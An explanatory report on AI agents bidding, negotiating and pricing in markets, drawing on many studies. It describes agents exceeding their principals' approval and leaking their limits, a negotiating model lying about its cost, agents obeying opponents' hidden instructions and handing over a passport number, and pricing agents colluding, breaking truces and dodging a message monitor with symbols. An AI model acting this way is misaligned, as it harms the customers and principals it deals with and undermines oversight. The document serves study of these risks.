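Someone whose agent will bid in a second-price auction should therefore explain the payment rule to it and leave out advice about rivals. The two additions that helped were each statistically significant on their own, but not after correcting for all 20 changes the researchers tried. The models' explanations also didn't improve with their bids. None of the 600 plans they wrote after reading the statement about winning and paying repeated its point, so a user couldn't have judged the improvement by reading the agent's reasoning.

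Newer models mostly no longer need these prompts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 when it read the standard rules. But when the same auction was described differently, with the other bids setting a "price to win", Claude's average error rose to $8.70. In 145 plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value against two rivals, but this was not a first-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two OpenAI models were unaffected. An auctioneer's wording of the rules could therefore change what a capable agent bids, whether by accident or on purpose.

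The choice of rules also affects when agents bid. In a marketplace modeled on eBay, Shah and colleagues found that 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. People behave in much the same way. Language models can also act as sellers. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that in second-price auctions where the seller sets a minimum price, models set lower minimums than people and earned more in total because more of their items sold.

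### Auctions with equal budgets

In all these auctions, a person with more money can outbid someone who wants the item more. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to data and priority in a queue. Agents could also pay each other for concessions. If two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for currency and spend it on something its user cares about more.

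The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of resources. A division passes his *envy test* if nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits, a room by the beach costs 60 and a room in the city costs 40. Ana takes the beach room and keeps 40 credits, and Ben takes the city room and keeps 60. Each could have afforded the other's choice, so neither has reason to envy the other, and the result depends on what they want rather than how rich they are.

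Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. More capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets may not give people equal chances. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to have their preferences counted. A fair division may also produce less total value than the best possible one, a loss economists call the *price of fairness*. Finally, ideas of fairness vary between cultures and lead to different divisions. Equal budgets favor one such idea, giving the same 100 credits to someone who needs computing time for an urgent medical problem and someone who wants it for a game.

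Honest bidding takes little skill, so a truthful auction could reduce the advantage of more capable agents, but agents may not bid honestly if their credits have no use outside the auctions. An agent then gains nothing by having credits left at the end, so it will try to win as much value as its budget allows, as an autobidder does. The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy no longer applies. Letting users sell credits for ordinary money would give agents a reason to save, but richer users could then buy more credits, and the budgets would no longer be equal.

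## What should an agent disclose, and what should it believe?

A buyer's agent can safely reveal its principal's limit in a second-price auction, because that figure can't raise the price the principal pays. In haggling, it can. Agents that haggle can also claim anything without penalty, and nobody has to believe them. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk carries information only as far as the two sides' interests overlap. Suppose a customer asks a bicycle shop's agent how much to spend. The agent knows what amount would suit him best, but the customer knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The shop wants him to spend $100 more than that amount, and each side does worse the further his spending is from the amount it prefers. The customer can't rely on an exact recommendation, because the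 agent would add $100 if he followed it, and $200 if he subtracted $100 to correct for that.

He can learn something from a vaguer answer. Suppose the agent says either "basic" or "good", and he spends $150 if he hears "basic" and $650 if he hears "good". When $300 would suit him best, the shop wants him to spend $400, which is $250 away from both amounts, so its agent is indifferent between the two words. The agent prefers "basic" when the amount that would suit him best is below $300, and "good" when it is above. His response is also reasonable, because $150 and $650 are the midpoints of the two ranges. No equilibrium conveys more than two levels. If the shop wanted him to spend only $10 extra, its agent could convey up to seven levels, and if it wanted $250 extra or more, he would learn nothing from the agent.

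The buyer's agent learns little from a bicycle seller's claim about her limit, because whether her limit is $60 or $80, she gains if the agent believes it is $95. But both sides also want to avoid missing a worthwhile sale, and Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that this can make some talk informative. A buyer with a high limit may admit that he is keen, because this keeps the talks going, even though he will probably pay more. A buyer with a low limit gains less from a sale, so he has less reason to say he is keen.

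### The cost of candor and of silence

Suppose again that the seller would take as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100. If both agents reveal these limits and split the difference, the price is $80. If only the seller's agent is candid, the buyer's agent can claim that the buyer won't go above $70. If they then split the difference, the price is $65, and the seller gains $5 instead of $20. If the buyer's agent offers $60 and won't move, the seller gains nothing.

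When both sides hide their limits, they also lose some worthwhile sales, as when the bicycle's traders lost $20 of surplus by naming cautious prices. Silent agents may also miss gains that have little to do with limits. Suppose the seller has a lock she no longer needs, and the buyer was about to spend $20 on one. Mentioning the lock adds as much as $20 to the surplus and reveals almost nothing about how far she would lower her price. An agent can therefore talk more freely about what its principal has and wants than about how badly the principal wants it.

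In practice, an opponent that knows an agent's price limit may not exploit it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle with copies of themselves over cheap groceries and household goods. The less informed side got most of the surplus. Buyers got between 58% and 70% when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer did. The less informed agents did better because they asked for more. They opened with a price beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, while the informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more.

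A seller shouldn't rely on her opponents staying this soft, because firms have an obvious reason to train their agents to maximize profit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, it got better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and the seller together made them bargain more aggressively and lowered their combined gains.

### When everyone knows everyone's limit

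A marketplace could avoid one-sided candor by revealing everyone's limits. The legal scholar Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, suggested that AI could make it normal to reach a "quick and predictable agreement in the middle of a visible bargaining range", though he expected sophisticated negotiators to shift that range in their favor. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested what happens when agents can see the range. They put ten models into three kinds of market and told every agent to maximize its own gain. Some agents got exact figures about the other agents, while the rest got only a coarse hint, such as a ranking.

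Giving agents exact figures did the most harm in double auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price for one item. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Pairs traded in that order, at the midpoint of their two prices, until a bid was lower than its ask. Agents with coarse information knew the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, while agents with full information knew all the amounts. The table shows the share of the available gains that five of the models achieved.

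| | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 97% | 78% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with full information. Sellers asked for more above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in all but one, so many bids fell short of the asks. The agents still found suitable trading partners, since the pairs that their prices formed could have produced more than 99% of the available gains under both conditions.

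The bicycle sale shows how this can happen. An agent that knows only its own principal's limit risks losing the sale if it names a price far from that limit, so the seller's agent might ask $70 and the buyer's agent might bid $85. They trade at $77.50. If each agent learns the other side's limit, the seller's agent may ask $90 because the buyer would pay $100, and the buyer's agent may bid $70 because the seller would take $60. There is then no sale. The agents know both limits but still don't know which price to name. Any price from $60 to $100 is an equilibrium if both name it, and in a sealed auction they can't talk or try again.

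The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Full information reduced trade mainly in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile sale had a large surplus, which left the most room for ambitious prices. Where that surplus was small, several models completed more trades with full information. Pairing different models didn't prevent the losses, which ranged from 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points across all six pairings of four models.

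When agents could exchange offers, full information sometimes helped. In bargaining over a single item with up to six messages, it improved seven models' results on a score that rewards both reaching a deal and dividing the surplus evenly. Grok 4.7 was one of the three models that did worse. It reached agreement every time, up from 80%, but its average score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. An even split scores 1, while a $40 surplus split roughly $38 to $2 would score 0.17. Whoever made the first offer took most of the surplus. Grok's sellers got 98.7% of it when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

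Agents also bartered goods that they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, an agent needs only a ranking of the other side's preferences to know which way to trade. Exact values also show how poor a deal the other side would still accept. The combined gains of GPT-6 Sol agents fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% when they got exact values instead of rankings, and they made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

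Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact values to a mediator, a third copy of the model with instructions to maximize the total gain. It proposed a trade that each side could accept or refuse, and the results came close to the maximum for all four models in this test. A marketplace could therefore use private information to find good trades without revealing it to rivals. But they gave the mediator the true values, while real principals would have a reason to misreport theirs. They also ran the models at low reasoning effort and didn't measure how much the models' answers would vary across repeated runs of the same market.

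### Whom to believe

Agents in most negotiations have to judge claims that may be false. In one of the study's bargaining games, where each agent knew only its own figure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of $26.60. The buyer offered $23.30, then $25, then $26, and each time the seller falsely replied that the offer was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the seller had correctly calculated that it would make $2.60 by selling at $25. The buyer believed the claim and inferred that the cost was probably a little above $25. The seller turned down a profit of $3.60 at $26, the talks failed, and the two sides lost a surplus of $4.20. One conversation can't show that the lie caused the failure.

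An agent with several sources can compare their reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a careful agent could eventually identify the liar, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the company's Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better.

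Suspicion can also be a mistake. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar gap across 15 models. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, and single agents with all the information 80.7%. The groups settled too early on what everyone knew, and their members didn't consider what others might have left unsaid.

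As Anthropic points out, making an agent more trusting or more suspicious of everyone would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. An agent needs to consider who is speaking and what they stand to gain. The members of a hiring group want the same result, so an unexpected fact from one of them deserves attention, while a seller's statement about her own limit deserves very little.

Evidence makes the speaker's motives less important. A seller can show a mechanic's report on the bicycle, and a buyer who knows she has one can learn something even if she withholds it. Suppose the bicycle is equally likely to be worth $100, $80 or $60 to the buyer. If he would pay the average of $80 without seeing a report, the owner of a $100 bicycle will show hers. The average of the rest is then $70, so the owner of an $80 bicycle will show hers too, and anyone who stays silent must have a $60 bicycle.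 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument separately in 1981. The argument works poorly when the buyer can't tell whether a report exists. Where it does work, privacy is harder to protect, because an agent that withholds a document may reveal roughly what it contains.

Weighing claims carefully does little good if an agent takes the first acceptable offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated markets in which assistants bought restaurant meals and contractors' services for consumers, while other agents represented competing businesses. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. The study also found weaknesses to manipulation across models. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the search system worked ideally,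 and results got much worse as the markets grew. Newer models may not share the bias toward first proposals, but a consumer can guard against it by telling an agent to collect several offers before it chooses. A marketplace could also hold back all offers until a deadline, so that businesses would gain nothing by answering first.

### Privacy and consent

An agent often knows more about its principal than a price limit. In Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and similar matters while knowing details such as the principal's diagnosis, account balance or urgent deadline. They need the principal's approval to share certain documents. Each request for approval is private and uses one turn.

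The 17 models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and 16 of them revealed it more often than they broke it. One agent for an internet customer asked for a $165 credit but warned that she would file a complaint unless they settled "at or above $145", and she got exactly $145. To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to two small models' opening messages. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, adding it reduced the principal's gain by about 30% of the maximum possible gain.

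Agents also accepted terms or shared documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Some principals tightened their limits partway through a negotiation, and 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one.

Agents that refuse to share anything also serve their principals badly. A refund desk in the benchmark improves its offer when it sees a valid receipt. A simple rule-based agent that shared harmless evidence, kept the limit secret and asked before accepting borderline offers succeeded in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model. (Its rules drew on knowledge of how the benchmark names sensitive documents, so the comparison flatters it somewhat.)

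Some opponents hid instructions in their messages, for example by presenting a request for identity details as an official check. Models complied in 5% to 57% of these cases, and one handed over a passport number and home address. False deadlines and invented policies had no detectable effect on how often agents served their principals faithfully. The surest protection is to give an agent personal details only when the negotiation requires them.

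### How honest to be with the other side

An agent can keep a limit secret without lying about it. Lawyers face the same choice. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to someone else, but generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The official comment adds that negotiators ordinarily don't treat estimates of value, or statements about what a client would accept, as statements of material fact.

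Under these rules, the bicycle seller's agent could stay silent about her $60 limit and could probably claim that she won't go below $80. It couldn't say that old brakes are new, and inventing a rival buyer would be hard to defend.

The lawyers' exception for bluffing depends on both sides knowing the convention, and AI agents or the people they deal with may not know it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The agents opposite them averaged about 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A shopper haggling with a store's agent may be even more trusting.

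A stricter rule would let an agent decline to discuss its principal's limit but never misstate it. The agent would have to decline every time, because if a seller's agent revealed high limits and refused to discuss low ones, a buyer would infer from a refusal that the seller could go lower. Principals might lose little under this rule. In the grocery negotiations, the informed agents' misleading claims didn't get them better prices, although in *PieArena* the models that lied more won slightly larger shares.

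Strict honesty could even benefit principals if it were well known. A second buyer at $76 improved the seller's price under Nash's solution, but only because the first buyer's agent knew about the other offer. A claim that such an offer exists is ordinarily cheap talk, but it would be evidence if it came from a model with a record of never inventing offers. Every copy of the model could rely on that record. A seller could still deceive the first buyer by telling her own agent about a second buyer who doesn't exist, so the agent would need to see the offer before vouching for it.

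Liu counts false factual claims as a breach of an agent's duty of candor, but the published results cover only false claims made to the principal, such as asking for approval of an offer that the opponent never made. They don't show how often these models lied to their opponents.

The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had consulted law firms. Anthropic declined to comment. According to a Swedish account of the story, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the company has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". A signed document would clarify what the agent owes its user, but the other side could rely on the agent's honesty only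 if it could see the rules too.

Anthropic's Project Swap offers some evidence on how much agents lose by showing restraint. Colliander reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless and half to make sure that everyone also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the gain from upgrading Haiku to Opus. Agents may lose more by showing restraint when strangers bargain over money than when colleagues swap free books.

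## Can agents for rival sellers collude without being told to?

When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain less hard with each other, at least one of their principals usually loses money. But two rival sellers can both gain when their agents compete less hard, because customers pay higher prices. Many firms now let software set their prices, so economists have asked whether pricing agents will keep prices high when their owners have asked them only to make a profit.

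### Why repetition matters

Suppose two shops sell the same model of bicycle. Each pays $60 wholesale, and one customer a day will pay up to $100. The customer buys from the cheaper shop, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $100, each earns $20 a day on average. But a shop that charges $99.99 gets every customer and earns almost $40 a day. The other shop then has the same reason to go lower, and this continues until the price is about $60 and neither shop makes a profit. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price competition in 1883.

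If the shops compete every day, each can make tomorrow's price depend on what happens today. Suppose *n* shops all charge $100 until one of them undercuts, and then all charge $60 forever. The threat is credible, because a shop whose rivals charge $60 can't do better than to charge $60 too. Let *δ* be each shop's discount factor for a day's delay. A shop that sticks to $100 earns 40/*n* a day, which is worth

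(40/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = 40/(*n*(1 − *δ*))

A shop that undercuts earns almost 40 today and nothing afterwards. Sticking to $100 is at least as good when 40/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ 40, or

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two shops therefore need a discount factor of at least 1/2, three need 2/3 and eight need 7/8. If an owner values next year's money 10% less than today's and the agents reset prices daily, the daily discount factor is above 0.999, which is high enough to sustain a cartel of thousands of shops.

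A cartel also has to notice when a member undercuts the others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for two sellers who detect a price cut only with probability *ρ*. For the bicycle shops, the condition is *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *ρ*), so the required discount factor rises from 1/2 when detection is certain to 2/3 when a cut has an even chance of going unnoticed.

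These conditions show that collusion is possible, but not that it will occur. The $40 cancels out of the first condition, so shops patient enough to sustain $100 could also sustain $80 or $61. Charging $60 every day is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Researchers have to let agents play the game to find out which price they reach.

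### From trial and error to language models

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. The sellers offered slightly different products, so one that charged a little more kept some customers. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium if the sellers competed only once, was about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about $1.92. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price.

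Critics doubted that such collusion would matter in practice, because the algorithms needed long and costly training and competitors could exploit them. Algorithms that use other learning methods often compete rather than collude. Bichler and colleagues paired seven such methods in a market with identical goods, and 25 of the 28 pairings reached competitive prices within ten million rounds.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still ended up above the competitive level.

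The wording of the prompt affected how high the agents set prices. One version ended with an instruction not to "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Agents given the first version made profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues reran the experiment with that version in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79.

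The researchers also reset some runs partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount, so the aim of avoiding a price war seems to be part of the explanation.

However, the agents risked little by undercutting each other. Even with the more collusive prompt, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent on average in the next round. That average comes from ordinary price changes, and deliberate undercutting might have met a stronger response. But the response was far milder than the punishment in the bicycle example, so a seller that tried undercutting its rival might have found it profitable.

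### When agents can talk

In 2026, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. All had the same wholesale price of 10, and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

Without communicating directly, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical sellers who were competing would also match prices, at about 10. Anthropic doesn't report the agents' prices, so their agreements in the private channel are clearer evidence of collusion.

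*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) gave the buyers agents too. Five GPT-4.1 sellers offered metal that cost them $80 per lot, and five buyers valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. When sellers could message one another, their private reasoning showed more coordination and their asking prices grew more alike. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages.

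With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 could balance supply and demand. Prices slightly above $90, the midpoint that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, therefore aren't proof of collusion. Coordination also didn't clearly raise profits. Sellers who could talk earned $451 in total, compared with $613 for those who couldn't, although results varied widely between sessions. The sellers who could talk charged more but earned less, so they must have sold fewer lots. Buyers who refuse high prices can therefore make a cartel unprofitable.

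Sellers' agents may also break their agreements. The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs and finished with the highest average balance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

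### Markets with different agents

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which tend to act alike in other games too, but real competitors may buy their agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether mixing models makes collusion less likely. The study ran 11 combinations of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models 20 times each, and in each run the sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating. It used Calvano's market with four sellers instead of two, which made the competitive price $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

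The table shows eight of the combinations. Extra profit is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price, and customer benefit is the reverse.

| Sellers' agents | Average price | Extra profit | Customer benefit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | $1.91 | 79% | 21% | 19 |
| **Four Gemini** | $2.29 | 72% | −19% | 19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | $1.51 | 24% | 76% | 14 |
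| **Four GPT** | $2.62 | −15% | −11% | 0 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | $2.08 | 92% | −1% | 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | $1.82 | 73% | 32% | 14 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | $1.56 | 33% | 69% | 16 |
| **One of each** | $1.41 | 2% | 94% | 5 |

Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude made more extra profit than markets with only one of them, while the market with one of each model came close to competitive profits. On average, mixed markets made 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets made 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied sellers who chose quantities instead of prices, and also found that pairs of agents from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider.

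The opening prices explain much of Lee's pattern. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, and both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at $3.00, which left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The GPT agents' prices also drifted far above the monopoly price. Both customers and sellers lost in these markets, so it is hard to see the sellers as successful cartels.

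Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and stronger models may price differently. Keppo and colleagues tested two patient GPT-5-mini agents, which settled on a price of $2.31, again above what a monopolist would charge.

Other differences between sellers had larger effects. Keppo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a small DeepSeek model in the two-seller market. Two agents told to value the future settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. That markup fell to 10% when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learning agent never settled on a stable price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

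With five sellers, the agents' prices didn't settle, but they were still about 15% above the competitive price of about $1.31. The paper also concludes that collusion broke down with five sellers, but it bases this on the price being only 3% above $1.47, which is the competitive price when the same market has two sellers.

Laboratory markets are also simpler than real ones, where costs change, new firms enter and managers intervene. Still, Fish and colleagues found high prices even when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product, and Bichler and colleagues found them even with identical goods, where undercutting is most tempting. Some evidence also comes from real markets, but it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German gas stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing algorithms but not when only one did. Keppo and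 colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for similar studies.

### Who gains and who loses

In the bicycle example, a customer who pays $100 instead of $60 loses what the shops gain. In most markets, customers lose more than the sellers gain, because some of them stop buying. If Lee's four sellers all moved from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit would rise by 0.48 per round and their customers' surplus would fall by 0.66. The difference of 0.18 is lost because another 22% of potential customers would buy nothing. Agents can also cooperate in ways that benefit everyone they represent, but the agents in a cartel don't represent its customers.

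The sellers don't share the gain equally. When Lee paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79. By charging 6 cents less, the DeepSeek sellers earned 87% of the extra profit available to each seller, while the Gemini sellers earned 59%. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents cut their prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts. The firm whose agent keeps prices up can therefore earn less than competitors that follow it at slightly lower prices.

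Buyers can collude too, at the seller's expense. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. Competition should have pushed their bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

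### What counts as an agreement

High prices alone don't usually prove illegal collusion. The US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law forbids firms from making agreements or engaging in "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Firms may generally watch and respond to competitors' public prices, so courts look for evidence of some contact or understanding.

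The messages in Anthropic's private channel would have been a textbook price-fixing agreement if people had sent them. The agents that only read the public listings did what any shopkeeper may legally do, even if their customers paid just as much. The law is less clear about who is responsible when agents reach an agreement that no person intended. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed price floors anyway.

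The owner of an agent that colludes may have acted in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no. They also quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who warned firms in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Authorities can also act on the information that competitors share. Keppo and colleagues describe how the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. They found that prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's history, which supports that approach. Lee points out that rules based on finding a culprit among the sellers are hard to apply, because the firm whose agent raised the price may have gained least, with the largest gain going to a firm that never raised its price.

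### What lowered prices

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but results conflict on whether this works. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. In *Institutional AI*, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices, but not to the competitive level.

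Firms would have good reason to leave out even an effective instruction. Two firms could lawfully have charged the competitive price of $1.47, so an instruction that makes them charge $1.04 costs them most of their legitimate profit. A regulator would also struggle to check every prompt. Asking agents to be less patient may not work either. When Fish and colleagues added a sentence saying that earlier profit is better than later profit, prices hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

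Monitoring what agents write has limits too. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, the average trade price fell to $86.24 when a monitor read the sellers' messages and the sellers knew they could lose their licenses. Once the monitor caught them colluding, they could send only five characters at a time, and some tried to coordinate with symbols such as a downward arrow. When a message from the chief executive also threatened to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins, the price rose to $96.16 despite the monitor. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine models and concluded that monitoring agents' stated reasoning can't be the only safeguard. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price.

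Changing what agents earn worked better for Garra. When the experiment deducted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, prices came close to the competitive level. Suppose the bicycle shops overcharge a customer by $40 and have a one-in-three chance of paying triple damages, or $120. Their expected payment is $40, which cancels the gain. A fixed fine is the same however high the price, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to overcharge less. Damages have this effect only if someone can detect the overcharge and prove it in court, which is difficult when the agents never exchanged a message.

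Adding an active new competitor lowered Garra's prices even more. A marketplace can also make undercutting more rewarding by showing cheaper sellers to more customers. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which this destabilized collusion between Q-learning agents. Hiding sellers' prices from their rivals would make cheating harder to detect, but doing so by removing public listings would make it harder for customers to compare prices.

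The way firms set up their agents can also affect prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. Prices moved toward the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds. The second setup is cheaper to run, and it did well against slower learning algorithms. But if all the sellers use language models, they can earn more with the first setup, so they have little reason to choose the one that is better for customers.

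## Can agents reach agreements that their principals could not?

The two bicycle shops could keep their price at $100 because they met again every day. Strangers who deal with each other only once have no future business to protect, so they may miss agreements that would benefit them both. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

Suppose two collectors agree to swap books by mail. Each book is worth $1 to its owner and $3 to the other collector. Each collector's agent can send the book or keep it, and neither agent sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The table shows the dollar value of what each collector ends up with.

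| | Second agent sends | Second agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent sends** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Keeping the book is the dominant strategy because it leaves a collector $1 better off whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore keep their books, and each collector gets $1 instead of the $3 the swap would have given them.

Promises alone don't help. An agent can promise to send its book whether or not it intends to, and even an agent that believes the other's promise gets its principal $4 by keeping its book and only $3 by sending it. An unconditional binding commitment also fails, because if the first agent has to send its book, the second can keep its own and get its principal $4. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the problem can be solved if each agent makes a binding commitment to send its book on the condition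 that the other has made the same commitment.

People make conditional commitments by signing contracts. Suppose the collectors agree that anyone who keeps a book owes the other $2. A collector who keeps a book while the other sends one now gets $2 instead of $4, and the one who sends gets $2 instead of nothing. Sending is now each collector's best choice, whatever the other does. But few people would go to court to enforce a contract over a $3 book.

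*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on six recent language models in four games of this kind. Without them, all six models consistently made the selfish choice. The models cooperated most when they could agree on payment contracts or hand the decision to a mediator that had published its plan. In the book swap, a mediator could plan to send both books if both agents delegate to it and, if only one does, to hold back that agent's book. Repeated play also helped, but much less when agents faced different partners. Payment contracts and mediators both require someone both sides trust to carry them out.

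### Programs that read each other

Principals can also use software to make commitments that the other side can check. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each principal submits a program that chooses a move after reading the text of the other's program. For the book swap, both principals could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, send the book. Otherwise, keep it."

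If both submit it, the programs match and each collector gets $3. If one collector submits anything else, the other's program keeps its book, so the one who switched gets at most $1. Neither can gain by being the only one to change programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always keep the book, so readable programs make the swap possible but don't guarantee it.

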